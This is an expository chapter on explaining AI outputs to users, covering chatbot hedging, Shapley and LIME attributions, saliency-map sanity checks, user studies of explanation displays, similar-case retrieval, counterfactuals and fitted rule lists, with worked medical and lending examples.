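A hedge as strong as "I'm not sure" nearly stops people from using the answer, so a model needs to use it only for answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and people accept 4% of its hedged answers and 92% of the others. Without hedges, they accept 184 wrong answers. If the chatbot hedges 140 answers, of which 100 are wrong, they accept 96 wrong answers and reject about 35 right ones they would otherwise have accepted. If it hedges 140 answers at random,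 they accept about 159 wrong answers and reject about 99 right ones they would otherwise have accepted.

Newer models have replaced GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, so the results for those models no longer show how much people misjudge current chatbots. Higher accuracy alone would change the size of the error. A reader who is 90% sure of every answer is badly overconfident if the model is right 60% of the time but well calibrated if it is right 90% of the time, although she still cannot tell which answers are wrong. The effect of longer explanations is more likely to persist because it concerns how people read, but it also needs testing with current models.

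A designer can check a current model's wording much as they would check its percentages. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) compares how several language models express confidence in words. For its data, a language model wrote 50 sentences giving the same answer to a question, at five levels from high confidence to refusing to reply, and people annotated the expressions. A designer could collect the phrases that a chatbot uses on questions with known answers, count how often each phrase comes with a right answer, and ask users how likely they think such an answer is to be right. If answers that begin "I'm fairly sure" are right 95% of the time but users think they have a 70% chance of being right, the designer should have the chatbot use a stronger phrase.

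## Showing which parts of the input mattered

A low confidence score can prompt a physician to examine a patient more closely, but it doesn't show her where to look. Feature attribution might, because it scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes it as one of the most common ways to explain a model after training.

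The display depends on the type of input. For a list of measurements, the program usually draws a bar chart, with bars pointing one way for measurements that raised the output and the other way for those that lowered it. For text, it colours the words with the highest scores. For an image, it overlays a heatmap with the strongest colours on the areas that mattered most. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a hypothetical model that diagnoses flu. The bars show the doctor that sneezing and a headache counted for the diagnosis and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. She can then use her medical knowledge to judge whether these are good reasons.

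These bars look like the weights of evidence for the ulcer patient, but those weights were the model's own calculation. For a neural network, a second program has to calculate the scores afterwards, and "contributed" has more than one reasonable definition.

### Dividing up a risk score

Suppose a sepsis model uses only two signs: fever and high blood lactate, which builds up when tissues are short of oxygen.

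| | Normal lactate | High lactate |
|---|---|---|
| **No fever** | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Fever** | 0.3 | 0.8 |

A patient with a fever and high lactate has a risk score of 0.8. The simplest way to explain the score is to remove one sign at a time and see how much it drops. Without the fever the score would be 0.2, so this method attributes 0.6 to fever. Without the high lactate it would be 0.3, so the method attributes 0.5 to lactate. These amounts add up to 1.1, but the patient's score is only 0.7 higher than that of someone with neither sign. Fever alone adds 0.2 and high lactate alone adds 0.1. The other 0.4 appears only when both are present, and the method counts it twice, once for each sign.

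Shapley values avoid the double counting. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. To compute them, the program starts from a patient with neither sign, adds the signs in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the model's output.

| Order | Fever adds | High lactate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then lactate | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
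| Lactate, then fever | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| **Average** | **0.4** | **0.3** |

The shares now add up to 0.7, and each sign gets half of the joint effect. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Shapley values are the only attributions with all four of these properties: the shares add up to the full difference, inputs that play the same role get the same share, an input that never affects the output gets nothing, and the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each model.

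In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP, a widely used method, on this idea. Its main practical difficulty is the number of combinations, which is four for two signs but more than a million for 20. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows. SHAP's general-purpose version therefore approximates the values, assuming that the inputs are independent.

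### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method by Ribeiro and his co-authors, approximates a model's behaviour near a single case without examining its internals.

1. The program divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts deleted or greyed out.
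3. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. It picks a small number of parts, perhaps six or ten, and finds the weighted sum of them that best matches the recorded outputs. The display shows the weights in that sum.

If *f*(*z*) is the model's output for a copy *z*, *g*(*z*) the output of the simple sum and π(*z*) the copy's weight, the last step looks for the sum that minimises

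Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]².

The sepsis example has only four possible copies. If all four have equal weight, the best sum gives 0.4 to fever and 0.3 to lactate, the same as the Shapley values. If the original has a weight of 1, each copy with one sign has 0.5, and the copy with neither has 0.1, fever gets 0.52 and lactate gets 0.42. If the program ignores the copy with neither sign, fever gets 0.6 and lactate gets 0.5, the same as removing one sign at a time. The bars therefore depend on weights that the physician never sees.

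The simple sum may also fit badly. With equal weights it predicts 0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7 for the four copies, so it misses every true score by 0.1. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful sum when the model's behaviour is far from additive near the case, and they suggest showing the user an estimate of how well the sum fits. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting is itself uncertain. For instance, the copies are random, so a second run can produce different bars for the same patient.

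### What a clinician could conclude

Removing one sign at a time shows what the score would be without that sign, which a physician may want to know. If she suspects that the thermometer is faulty, she can subtract 0.6 from 0.8 to find that the score would be 0.2 without the fever. But she can't subtract both numbers, because that would give a risk of −0.3.

She can't answer her question about the thermometer from the Shapley shares. Subtracting fever's share from the score gives 0.4, but the model would give 0.2 without the fever. If the hospital's alarm sounds above 0.35, she would wrongly conclude that it would have sounded without the fever. Another model might give 0.1 for neither sign, 0.5 for fever alone, 0.4 for lactate alone and 0.8 for both. Its Shapley shares are also 0.4 and 0.3, so she would see the same bars, but this model's score without the fever is high enough to set off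 the alarm.

The physician learns from either pair of numbers that the model used both signs and that fever counted somewhat more. She doesn't learn whether the patient has sepsis or what treatment would help. Paracetamol might lower the temperature, and therefore the score, without treating the infection. The table of four scores would be more useful than either pair because it shows that the combination of signs strongly affects the score, which she can compare with what she knows about sepsis. But a table for ten signs would have 1,024 entries.

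### Methods that disagree

A designer who tries several explanation methods on the same case will often get different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists what they count as disagreement between explanations, and used the answers to measure how often methods disagree. Of those interviewed, 84% said they had encountered the problem in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) repeats a warning that people faced with conflicting explanations have little evidence about which to trust, and proposes training models so that the methods agree more. That would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

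Even two versions of the same method can disagree. Every patient has a temperature, so a program that "removes" it has to substitute another value, drawn either from patients in general or only from patients who resemble this one in the remaining measurements. For example, the intensive-care model doubles creatinine and ignores urea. If a patient has 1.5 for both, where the average is 0, drawing from patients in general gives creatinine all 3 points of the score and urea none. If the two measurements nearly always match, drawing from similar patients gives each about 1.5 points, because the urea level is enough to predict the creatinine. A physician could easily mistake one chart for the other, although the first shows how the model calculates the score and the second shows which measurements carry the information.

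A better method would not remove the difficulty when equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, shows that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose one model relies more on creatinine, and after retraining an equally accurate one relies more on urea. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change after retraining, and a stable one would be wrong about one of the models. The only way to avoid both problems is to leave the two inputs unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. To avoid implying an order, a display for a physician might combine creatinine and urea in one bar labelled "kidney function".

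### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the model

People tend to judge a heatmap by whether it highlights the right object, which can be a poor test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two better ones. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so the heatmap should change a great deal. In the second, they trained a network on images with random labels. This network learns nothing useful about the real categories, so its heatmaps should not highlight the features that identify them.

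Only two of the methods fully passed both tests, and several did badly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes how the heatmaps for a picture of a bird changed as the network's weights became random. One method measures how much the output would change with a slight change in each pixel, and its map changed greatly. Another multiplies this measure by the pixel's own value, so the picture itself is part of the calculation and the outline of the bird stayed visible throughout. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts that in the test with random labels, a network could identify digits no better than chance, yet many methods still drew a sensible-looking map of a handwritten zero.

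Adebayo and his co-authors compare the failures to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a photograph without a trained model. A heatmap's neat outline of a lung can come from the X-ray rather than the model, and a radiologist might mistake it for a sign of a careful model. Numerical comparisons detected changes in some maps that looked the same, but a radiologist has to judge by eye. A designer can run both tests before choosing a method, though passing them is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the model and still describe it wrongly.

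### What the scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, proves a more general limit. The limit applies to attribution methods that are complete (the scores add up to the full difference in output) and linear (the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the individual models' scores). Shapley values have both properties.

A lending model with one input, loan size, is enough to show the problem. Suppose the average predicted risk is 0.2 and this applicant's is 0.7. As the only input, loan size gets the whole difference of 0.5. The loan officer wants to know whether a slightly smaller loan would be safer. In one model, risk is still rising at this loan size, so a slightly smaller loan would be safer. In another, risk peaks at a smaller loan and then falls, perhaps because the bank demands security for large ones, so a slightly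 smaller loan would be riskier. Both models have the same average and the same prediction for this applicant, so both produce a bar of 0.5.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with many inputs when the range of possible models is rich enough. Someone who has only the attribution can then do no better than guess whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. They also show that two models can behave identically near a case and receive very different attributions. These are worst cases. A developer who knows that the risk can only rise with loan size can rule out the second model, and any summary of a complex model must leave something out. But the loan officer is asking an ordinary question, which the program could answer by running the model again with a smaller loan.

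Heatmaps also don't show what the model detected in the regions they highlight. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* tested this with scans from lung cancer screening. Occlusion means covering part of an image to see how much the output changes. When radiologists described the areas that most affected the model's output, they agreed on the main label for only 12% of them. A bright patch might reflect a nodule's shape, its density or something beside it, so radiologists can draw different conclusions from the same patch.

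An explanation can also highlight a sensible region when the model's answer is wrong. Ribeiro and his co-authors used LIME on a picture containing an acoustic guitar, which a Google network had labelled an electric guitar. LIME highlighted the fretboard, and they argue that this makes the network more trustworthy because its mistake was reasonable. A developer might agree, but a user who has to accept or reject the label would be more likely to accept a wrong one. Clinicians may be especially susceptible to this. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study of 112 clinicians and developers in which developers cared most about understanding the model, while clinicians wanted explanations that made clinical sense.

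### Whether people can read them

Even people who build models misread these displays. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted income from census records. Some got SHAP charts, and others got a generalized additive model with charts showing how it calculated its predictions. The researchers had planted faults in the data, such as changing the age to 38 for a tenth of the people with high incomes, which produced a spike in the predictions at that age. Only four of the 11 questioned the spike. One participant remarked that age 38 seemed to have the highest positive influence on income and decided that this made sense, without knowing why. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

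The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists, who had a tutorial to consult. When asked what the score axis meant on the chart for a single prediction, 5.6% described it accurately and 16.4% described it partly accurately. Another 23.4% more or less repeated the axis label, and the remaining 54.6% did not understand it. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions.

The researchers rearranged the names on the charts for about half of the participants, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they found the explanations just as reasonable as the others did and were about as willing to deploy the model. People who saw the additive model's charts read them more accurately and with less effort than people who saw SHAP charts. A loan officer or nurse would have less training and less time than these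 participants, but would know more about the cases.

### Information overload

A display can be accurate and readable and still draw attention away from the case. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York. In the first, 1,250 people saw eight facts about each apartment. Most also saw a model's prediction, and some of these saw the calculation behind it, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The model used either two or eight of the facts, but both versions gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from what people saw of the model.

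People who saw the two-fact calculation were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions any more closely, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who could see the calculation stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model made the best estimates, and those who saw the calculation made the worst.

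The second experiment, which used lower prices, showed the same pattern. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and showing the calculation did no detectable harm. The researchers suspected that the numbers had kept people from noticing the unusual number of bathrooms, so in the fourth experiment they showed some of the 800 participants a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those participants made larger corrections to the model's price, and the disadvantage of seeing the calculation essentially disappeared.

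This is consistent with information overload, although the message would also have helped people who had overlooked the bathrooms for another reason. The researchers also knew in advance which apartments the model would overprice. A working system would need a program to detect unusual cases, and that program would sometimes flag cases the model handles well.

The experiment showed people a linear model's coefficients, but a bar chart of SHAP values would have had the same weakness. For a linear model, a SHAP value is the coefficient multiplied by the input's difference from its average. If the average apartment had 1.5 bathrooms, the bar for a three-bathroom apartment would show 1.5 × $350,000 = $525,000. That bar would accurately describe the model's calculation, but it would not show the cause of the error, which was that the model did not compare the number of bathrooms with the number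 of bedrooms.

More detail also makes a model harder to follow. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output by hand and to predict how it would change with the input. Their accuracy fell as the number of arithmetic steps rose. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) provides more direct evidence of competition for attention. In this eye-tracking study of a prototype for scheduling nurses' shifts, explanations drew participants' gaze away from the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. Participants valued the explanations but accepted about as many recommendations as before and were no more confident in their decisions.

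### Right and wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared attributions with a confidence score on tasks where people and the model were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants either judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or answered law-school admission questions. For the reviews, one group worked alone, another saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw the words LIME picked out. Each person judged 50 reviews, and the model was right on 42 of them.

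On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time working alone and 89% when shown the model's answer and confidence. Adding highlights for the model's answer gave 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The highlights moved people towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, so gains on some reviews cancelled losses on others. The same happened with the admission questions, where the explanations were short arguments written by people. Highlighting phrases chosen by a person instead of by LIME produced no detectable improvement.

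The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers when the model's confidence was below about 89%. People then agreed with the model less often when it was unsure, as intended, but their final answers were no more accurate. Doubting the model helped only if they then found the right answer themselves.

Heatmaps had a similar weakness in a test of medical diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes. Each clinician assessed some patients without a model, some with a reasonably accurate model and some with a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*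 describes as showing where in the X-ray the model was looking. Without a model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Change in accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heatmap recovered only about two of the 11 points lost. The uncertainty range for this benefit is −2.7 to +7.2 points, so a moderate effect is possible, but even with a 7.2-point gain clinicians would have done worse than with no model.

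Other medical studies had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test with 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's prediction, and to only 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. Of the changes they made to their decisions because of the heatmap, 31% were for the worse or otherwise incorrect. In a pilot study of breast X-rays, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, radiologists often looked at the heatmap, sometimes before the model's suggestion, but seldom used the numerical attributions. Their diagnoses were correct 78% of the time when they consulted a correct suggestion, and incorrect 72% of the time when they consulted an incorrect one. Error rates did not differ significantly between the experimental groups.

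### Where attributions helped

In the best-known success, Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the model learned to recognise snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct, but the model had classified a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. At first, ten students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After LIME had highlighted the areas that influenced each prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

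The same researchers asked people on a crowdsourcing site to choose between two programs that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. One scored 94.0% on its test data but only 57.3% on web pages from elsewhere, because it relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. The other scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Most people who saw the highlighted words picked the program that did better on the web pages, although the other had the higher test score.

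In the wolf and religion tests, the model used something that anyone could recognise as irrelevant. The apartment model's fault was a missing comparison, which a display of what the model used wouldn't reveal. People in both tests were also judging a whole model from several examples, whereas a user with one photograph needs to know whether that prediction is right. Highlighted snow doesn't settle this, because the snow detector was right eight times out of ten and the snow doesn't show which kind of animal is standing in it. The wolf test also had no good model for comparison, so it can't show whether the highlights would have lowered people's trust in a good model too.

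Highlights can help with individual decisions when people can correct the model themselves. When people classified book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, those who saw highlights did about 5% better on the reviews the model got wrong than those who saw only the model's confidence. Most people could classify those reviews correctly without help, and the researchers suggest that seeing such obvious mistakes taught them to rely on the model less.

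A heatmap may also make checking easier by pointing to something a specialist can inspect at once. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images. When they saw heatmaps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about 25%. The heatmaps mostly coincided with the tumours that radiologists had outlined. But everyone read the images without heatmaps first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same images again.

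Showing users a selection of the scores may work better than showing all of them, as it did in the house-price experiment by Guo and colleagues. The best display may also depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different decisions may need different kinds of support. Its first study revealed information in stages to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation.

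Some teams find they don't need attributions. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows developers of a clinical system who had assumed that doctors would want SHAP, LIME or heatmaps. The doctors did not ask for detailed explanations, and the developers settled on a more detailed view of the output itself, which they called the 5-second prediction graph. One developer said the output, not the explanation methods, had convinced the clinicians. However, the team judged the graph by whether clinicians trusted it, so it still had to find out whether clinicians could tell when the predictions were wrong.

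## Showing similar cases, changed cases and simplified rules

Users have to interpret the weights shown in bar charts and heatmaps. A designer can instead show past cases that resemble the present one, a changed version of the case that would get a different output, or a few if-then rules that approximate the model. These displays are usually easier to read than a SHAP chart, but they may not help users recognise a wrong output.

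### How a program finds similar cases

The numbers from one of a neural network's later layers can serve as a compact description of an image, called an embedding. Images that the network processes in similar ways have embeddings that lie close together when plotted as points in space. To find similar cases, a program computes the new image's embedding and looks up the past images with the nearest embeddings.

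*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes such a program, SMILY, for pathologists who grade prostate cancer from tissue samples. The grade indicates how severe the cancer is and largely determines the treatment. SMILY represents each image as 128 numbers and shows about 15 of the nearest past images on a page with their diagnoses.

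The nearest images are not always the ones a pathologist needs. Glands, inflammation and excess stain in a tissue image can all affect the embedding, whether or not they matter for the diagnosis. The pathologist's idea of similarity also changes as she works. One pathologist explained that inflammation might be interesting at one point and a distraction at the next, so no fixed measure of distance would suit both.

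Cai and colleagues therefore added three tools for adjusting the search:

- *Region*: the pathologist crops the image, and SMILY searches with the cropped part.
- *Example*: she marks useful results, and SMILY searches with the average of their embeddings.
- *Concept*: she moves a slider to ask for more or less of a feature, such as fused glands.

To make the sliders, two pathologists marked which of 100 images contained each feature. A simple classifier then found the direction in the space that best separated images with the feature from images without it. Moving the slider shifts the search in that direction.

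Suppose an embedding has only two numbers and the new image is at (2, 2). The nearest past image, at (2, 3), shows a grade 3 cancer, and an image of a grade 4 cancer is further away at (5, 2). If "more fused glands" is the direction (1, 0), moving the slider by 2 shifts the search to (4, 2). The grade 4 image is now only 1 unit away and the grade 3 image about 2.2, so the grade 4 image comes first.

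Twelve pathologists each assessed six images that earlier pathologists had disagreed about, using SMILY for three and an ordinary ranked list for the other three. They rated the images they found with SMILY as more useful (4.7 out of 7, against 3.7) and thought SMILY was more capable. Their diagnoses were not detectably more accurate with SMILY, although a study this small could have missed a modest difference.

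The pathologists also used the tools to investigate surprising results. If SMILY returned images of a condition they had not considered, they could crop out the feature they thought had skewed the search and search again. This helped them work out whether the program had matched images on an irrelevant feature or they had missed something.

The same tools can make a pathologist too sure of her initial diagnosis. Some participants felt reassured when each adjustment brought up more images with the diagnosis they suspected. But when a pathologist refines a search by example, SMILY no longer uses the patient's image. If she marks two grade 4 images and the next page is full of grade 4 cancers, the results show that grade 4 cancers resemble each other but add no evidence about her patient. Cai and colleagues acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias and suggest alerting users when an adjustment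 increases the evidence for a diagnosis they are not considering.

### What the outcomes of similar cases reveal

The recorded outcomes of similar cases can help a user estimate both the risk for a new case and how often the model is wrong on cases like it. Suppose a program finds the 20 past patients most similar to one whom a sepsis model has flagged. If 12 of the 20 had sepsis, the new patient's chance of having it is perhaps 60%. If the program also stored the model's output for each patient, it can count how often the model was right. A count of 15 out of 20 suggests that the model is wrong about a quarter of the time on patients like this one.

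With only 20 patients, the model's true accuracy on this group could plausibly be between about 50% and 90%. Counting 200 patients would narrow the range but include less similar patients. The count should leave out patients used in training, because the model may do better on them than on new ones.

A search for the most similar cases returns results even when none are close. If the hospital's records cover only adults, a search for patients like a feverish two-year-old will still return 20 adults. The display should therefore show how close the matches are, or report that there are no close ones.

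Outcomes also depend on treatment. For a pneumonia patient with asthma, the display would show similar patients who survived and seem to confirm the model's low estimate of risk, although those patients had received intensive care. Listing each patient's treatment next to the outcome could help the physician notice the problem.

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition*, compared similar images with displayed probabilities as diagnostic aids. They trained one network to distinguish seven kinds of pigmented skin lesion, then asked 302 people, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, to diagnose images first without help and then with it. Seeing the network's probabilities for all seven diagnoses raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Seeing similar images with known diagnoses brought no improvement, although they were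 found using the same network. People spent an average of 16.5 seconds on the similar images, compared with 4.6 on the probabilities, and they enlarged fewer of the images as the test went on.

The layout may explain part of this result, because it showed the four nearest images for each of the seven diagnoses. If 18 of the 20 nearest images overall were melanomas, the user would still see four melanomas and 24 other lesions, and would have to compare them by eye. The layout hid how strongly the nearest images favoured one diagnosis, while the probabilities made this obvious. The layout suits a doctor who wants to rule out alternatives, as the pathologists who helped to design SMILY did. Tschandl and colleagues accept that another form of retrieval might work better.

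Averaged over the seven diagnoses, the network alone was right 77.7% of the time, so people who saw its probabilities did about as well as if they had always accepted its first choice. When the researchers altered the probabilities to favour a wrong diagnosis, people at every level of experience did worse than they had without help. The researchers did not run this test with similar images, so it is unclear whether people who saw a row of poor matches would have realised that something was wrong.

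### Changing the case until the output changes

A counterfactual is a changed version of the input for which the model would give a different output. Programs usually look for the smallest change that works. If *x* is the original case, *f* the model's decision and *d* a measure of how much two cases differ, the program searches for the *x*′ that minimises

*d*(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*).

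Suppose a lending model scores applicants by the formula 2 × income − 3 × loan, with both amounts in thousands of dollars, and recommends approval for scores of at least 30. An applicant who earns $30,000 a year and asks for $14,000 scores 18, so the model recommends refusal.

| | Income | Loan | Score | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original application** | $30,000 | $14,000 | 18 | – |
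| **Higher income** | $36,000 | $14,000 | 30 | $6,000 (20%) |
| **Smaller loan** | $30,000 | $10,000 | 30 | $4,000 (29%) |

Both changes are minimal, because any smaller change to the same item would leave the refusal in place. The change to the loan is smaller in dollars, but the change to the income is smaller as a percentage. Earning $3,000 more and borrowing $2,000 less would also reverse the refusal. Somebody has to choose the measure that determines which counterfactual the program shows.

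An applicant who wants to succeed next time needs a measure of how much effort each change would take. She could borrow less today, whereas a raise might take a year. But a smaller loan is useless if she needs $14,000 for a van. The program must also exclude impossible changes, such as becoming ten years younger. It can offer several options and let her choose, since she knows her circumstances better than the designer does. The bank may prefer a different option, because it earns more interest on larger loans.

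A counterfactual can show the loan officer what to check, though not whether the applicant will repay. Suppose the form asked for basic pay, and the applicant's payslips show another $7,000 from overtime. With an income of $37,000, the applicant would score 32, so the model would have recommended approval. The counterfactual with the smaller loan gives the officer nothing to check, because she already knows how much the applicant asked for. A useful measure of distance for the officer would reflect how likely each recorded fact is to be wrong, and by how much.

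A counterfactual can also show that a recommendation was based on a bad reason. If retyping the form without capital letters would have reversed the refusal, the officer has grounds to set the recommendation aside.

The size of the change shows how close an applicant is to the threshold. If an applicant needs only $200 more income, a small error in the record could change the decision. But a large change doesn't mean the model is reliable. This model ignores savings, so it would reject by a wide margin an applicant who has a low income but $50,000 in the bank and could easily repay.

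### Fitting rules to a learned model

LIME fits a simple model around one case. A developer can also fit a list of rules to a model's behaviour across all cases. *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) does this without looking inside the model.

1. The program estimates how the inputs are distributed in the training data.
2. It generates artificial cases from that distribution, often several times as many as there are real ones.
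3. It runs the model on each artificial case and records the output.
4. It fits an ordered list of if-then rules to those outputs.

The rules learn from the model's outputs and not from the true outcomes, so they imitate its mistakes as well as its successes. If *F* is the model, *R* the rule list and *n* the number of test cases, the fidelity of the list is

(1/*n*) Σ [*F*(*x*) = *R*(*x*)],

where the bracket counts as 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they differ. This is simply the share of cases on which the rules and the model give the same answer.

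Ming and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that used eight facts about a patient to predict diabetes. The method produced 22 rules with a fidelity of 91%. The first rule predicts diabetes whenever plasma glucose is above 176. The network was right about only roughly three-quarters of new patients, so a rule can match the network closely and still predict diabetes poorly.

Fidelity can also look high when the rules capture very little. If a model predicts "no diabetes" for 90 of 100 patients, the single rule "nobody has diabetes" has a fidelity of 90%. The physician needs the fidelity of the rule that covers her patient, because an average can hide a bad rule. RuleMatrix shows the fidelity of each rule separately, in green above 80%, yellow from 50% to 80% and red below 50%.

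Higher fidelity usually requires more rules. Di Castro and Bertini (2019) measured this in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* by fitting decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, to a neural network that predicted credit risk. The trees varied in size.

| Most questions asked about one applicant | Nodes in the tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 101 | 94.2% |
| 8 | 203 | 97.7% |
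| 10 | 291 | 99.3% |
| 12 | 319 | 99.9% |
| 14 | 325 | 100% |

A loan officer would not read a tree with 325 nodes, but she needs only the path for her own applicant, which has at most 14 questions. A path in the smallest tree has at most six questions, and that tree's prediction differs from the network's for about one applicant in 17. A large enough tree can match the network on every case it was fitted to by memorising those cases, so a designer should measure fidelity on new cases.

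### How much of the rule trace comes back

A path through such a tree is short and uses facts the officer knows, much like MYCIN's rule trace. But the path comes from a second model, which may reach the same answer as the original model by different steps.

The path also lacks intermediate conclusions that a physician could question separately, such as MYCIN's finding that an organism was facultative. Fitted rules go straight from the measurements to the output.

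The order of the rules can also mislead readers. In RuleMatrix, a rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule covered. If the tenth rule predicts "no diabetes" for patients over 50, it applies only to those who did not meet any of the first nine rules. A physician who sees the tenth rule by itself could easily take it as a claim about older patients in general.

Rules also need inputs that mean something to the user. Ming and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their method for images and speech.

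Unlike MYCIN, RuleMatrix shows how many past cases each rule covers and how often the model was wrong about them. In the diabetes example, the researchers used the fitted rules to look for patients the network often got wrong. They found a group of 62 who were over 32, with moderate glucose, a body mass index of at least 27 and no very high inherited risk. The network was right about only 56% of them, compared with 79% of all the patients in the same data. A physician whose patient belongs to this group has a good reason to order a test. The rules can serve this purpose without describing the network's reasoning, as long as they pick out a group with a known error rate. Because the researchers were searching for a group the network did badly on, some of the gap may be due to chance, and the figure needs checking on new patients.

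User studies have mostly tested whether people can read the rules. Nine people, six of them graduate students in computer science, answered 120 of 126 questions about RuleMatrix correctly. Di Castro and Bertini's five participants were also experienced in machine learning. Neither study tested whether the rules helped people tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

### Rules compared with examples

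van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, did run such a test. They asked healthy volunteers to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and to choose between a higher and a lower dose of insulin than usual. The volunteers saw facts such as the temperature and the exercise they planned, followed by a computer's advice. The advice came from an invented system with fixed rules, so the researchers could display its rules exactly, without fitting them to anything.

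One group saw the rule behind the advice and the threshold at which the advice would have changed, effectively a counterfactual. Another group saw two past situations, a similar one in which the same advice was correct and a different one in which the other advice was correct. A third group saw only the advice.

In the first experiment, with 45 people, the rules helped participants identify which fact had determined the advice. Neither display helped them predict the advice in new situations. People who saw rules felt they understood the system better, but participants' perceived understanding was unrelated to how well they did on the tests.

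In the second experiment, another 45 people practised on 18 cases with feedback and then made 30 decisions. The advice was right two-thirds of the time. Both displays made people follow it more often, even when it was wrong, and neither detectably improved their decisions. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

The design suggests why perfect fidelity was not enough. The system made mistakes because some of its thresholds were wrong. The correct rule called for a higher dose above 26°C, but the system used 31°C. On a 28°C day, the display could show the system's threshold accurately, but a participant would recognise the mistake only if she had learned the correct threshold during practice.

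The examples were flawed in a different way because they showed only past situations in which the advice had been correct. This made a system that was wrong a third of the time appear to have a perfect record. A fairer display would show past situations chosen only for their similarity, including those in which the advice had been wrong.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) found that people made better decisions with similar examples than with feature explanations. Participants thought aloud as they worked on two prediction tasks with a model's help and one of the two kinds of explanation. Feature explanations increased overreliance on the model and did not improve decisions. With examples, people and the model together did better than either alone.

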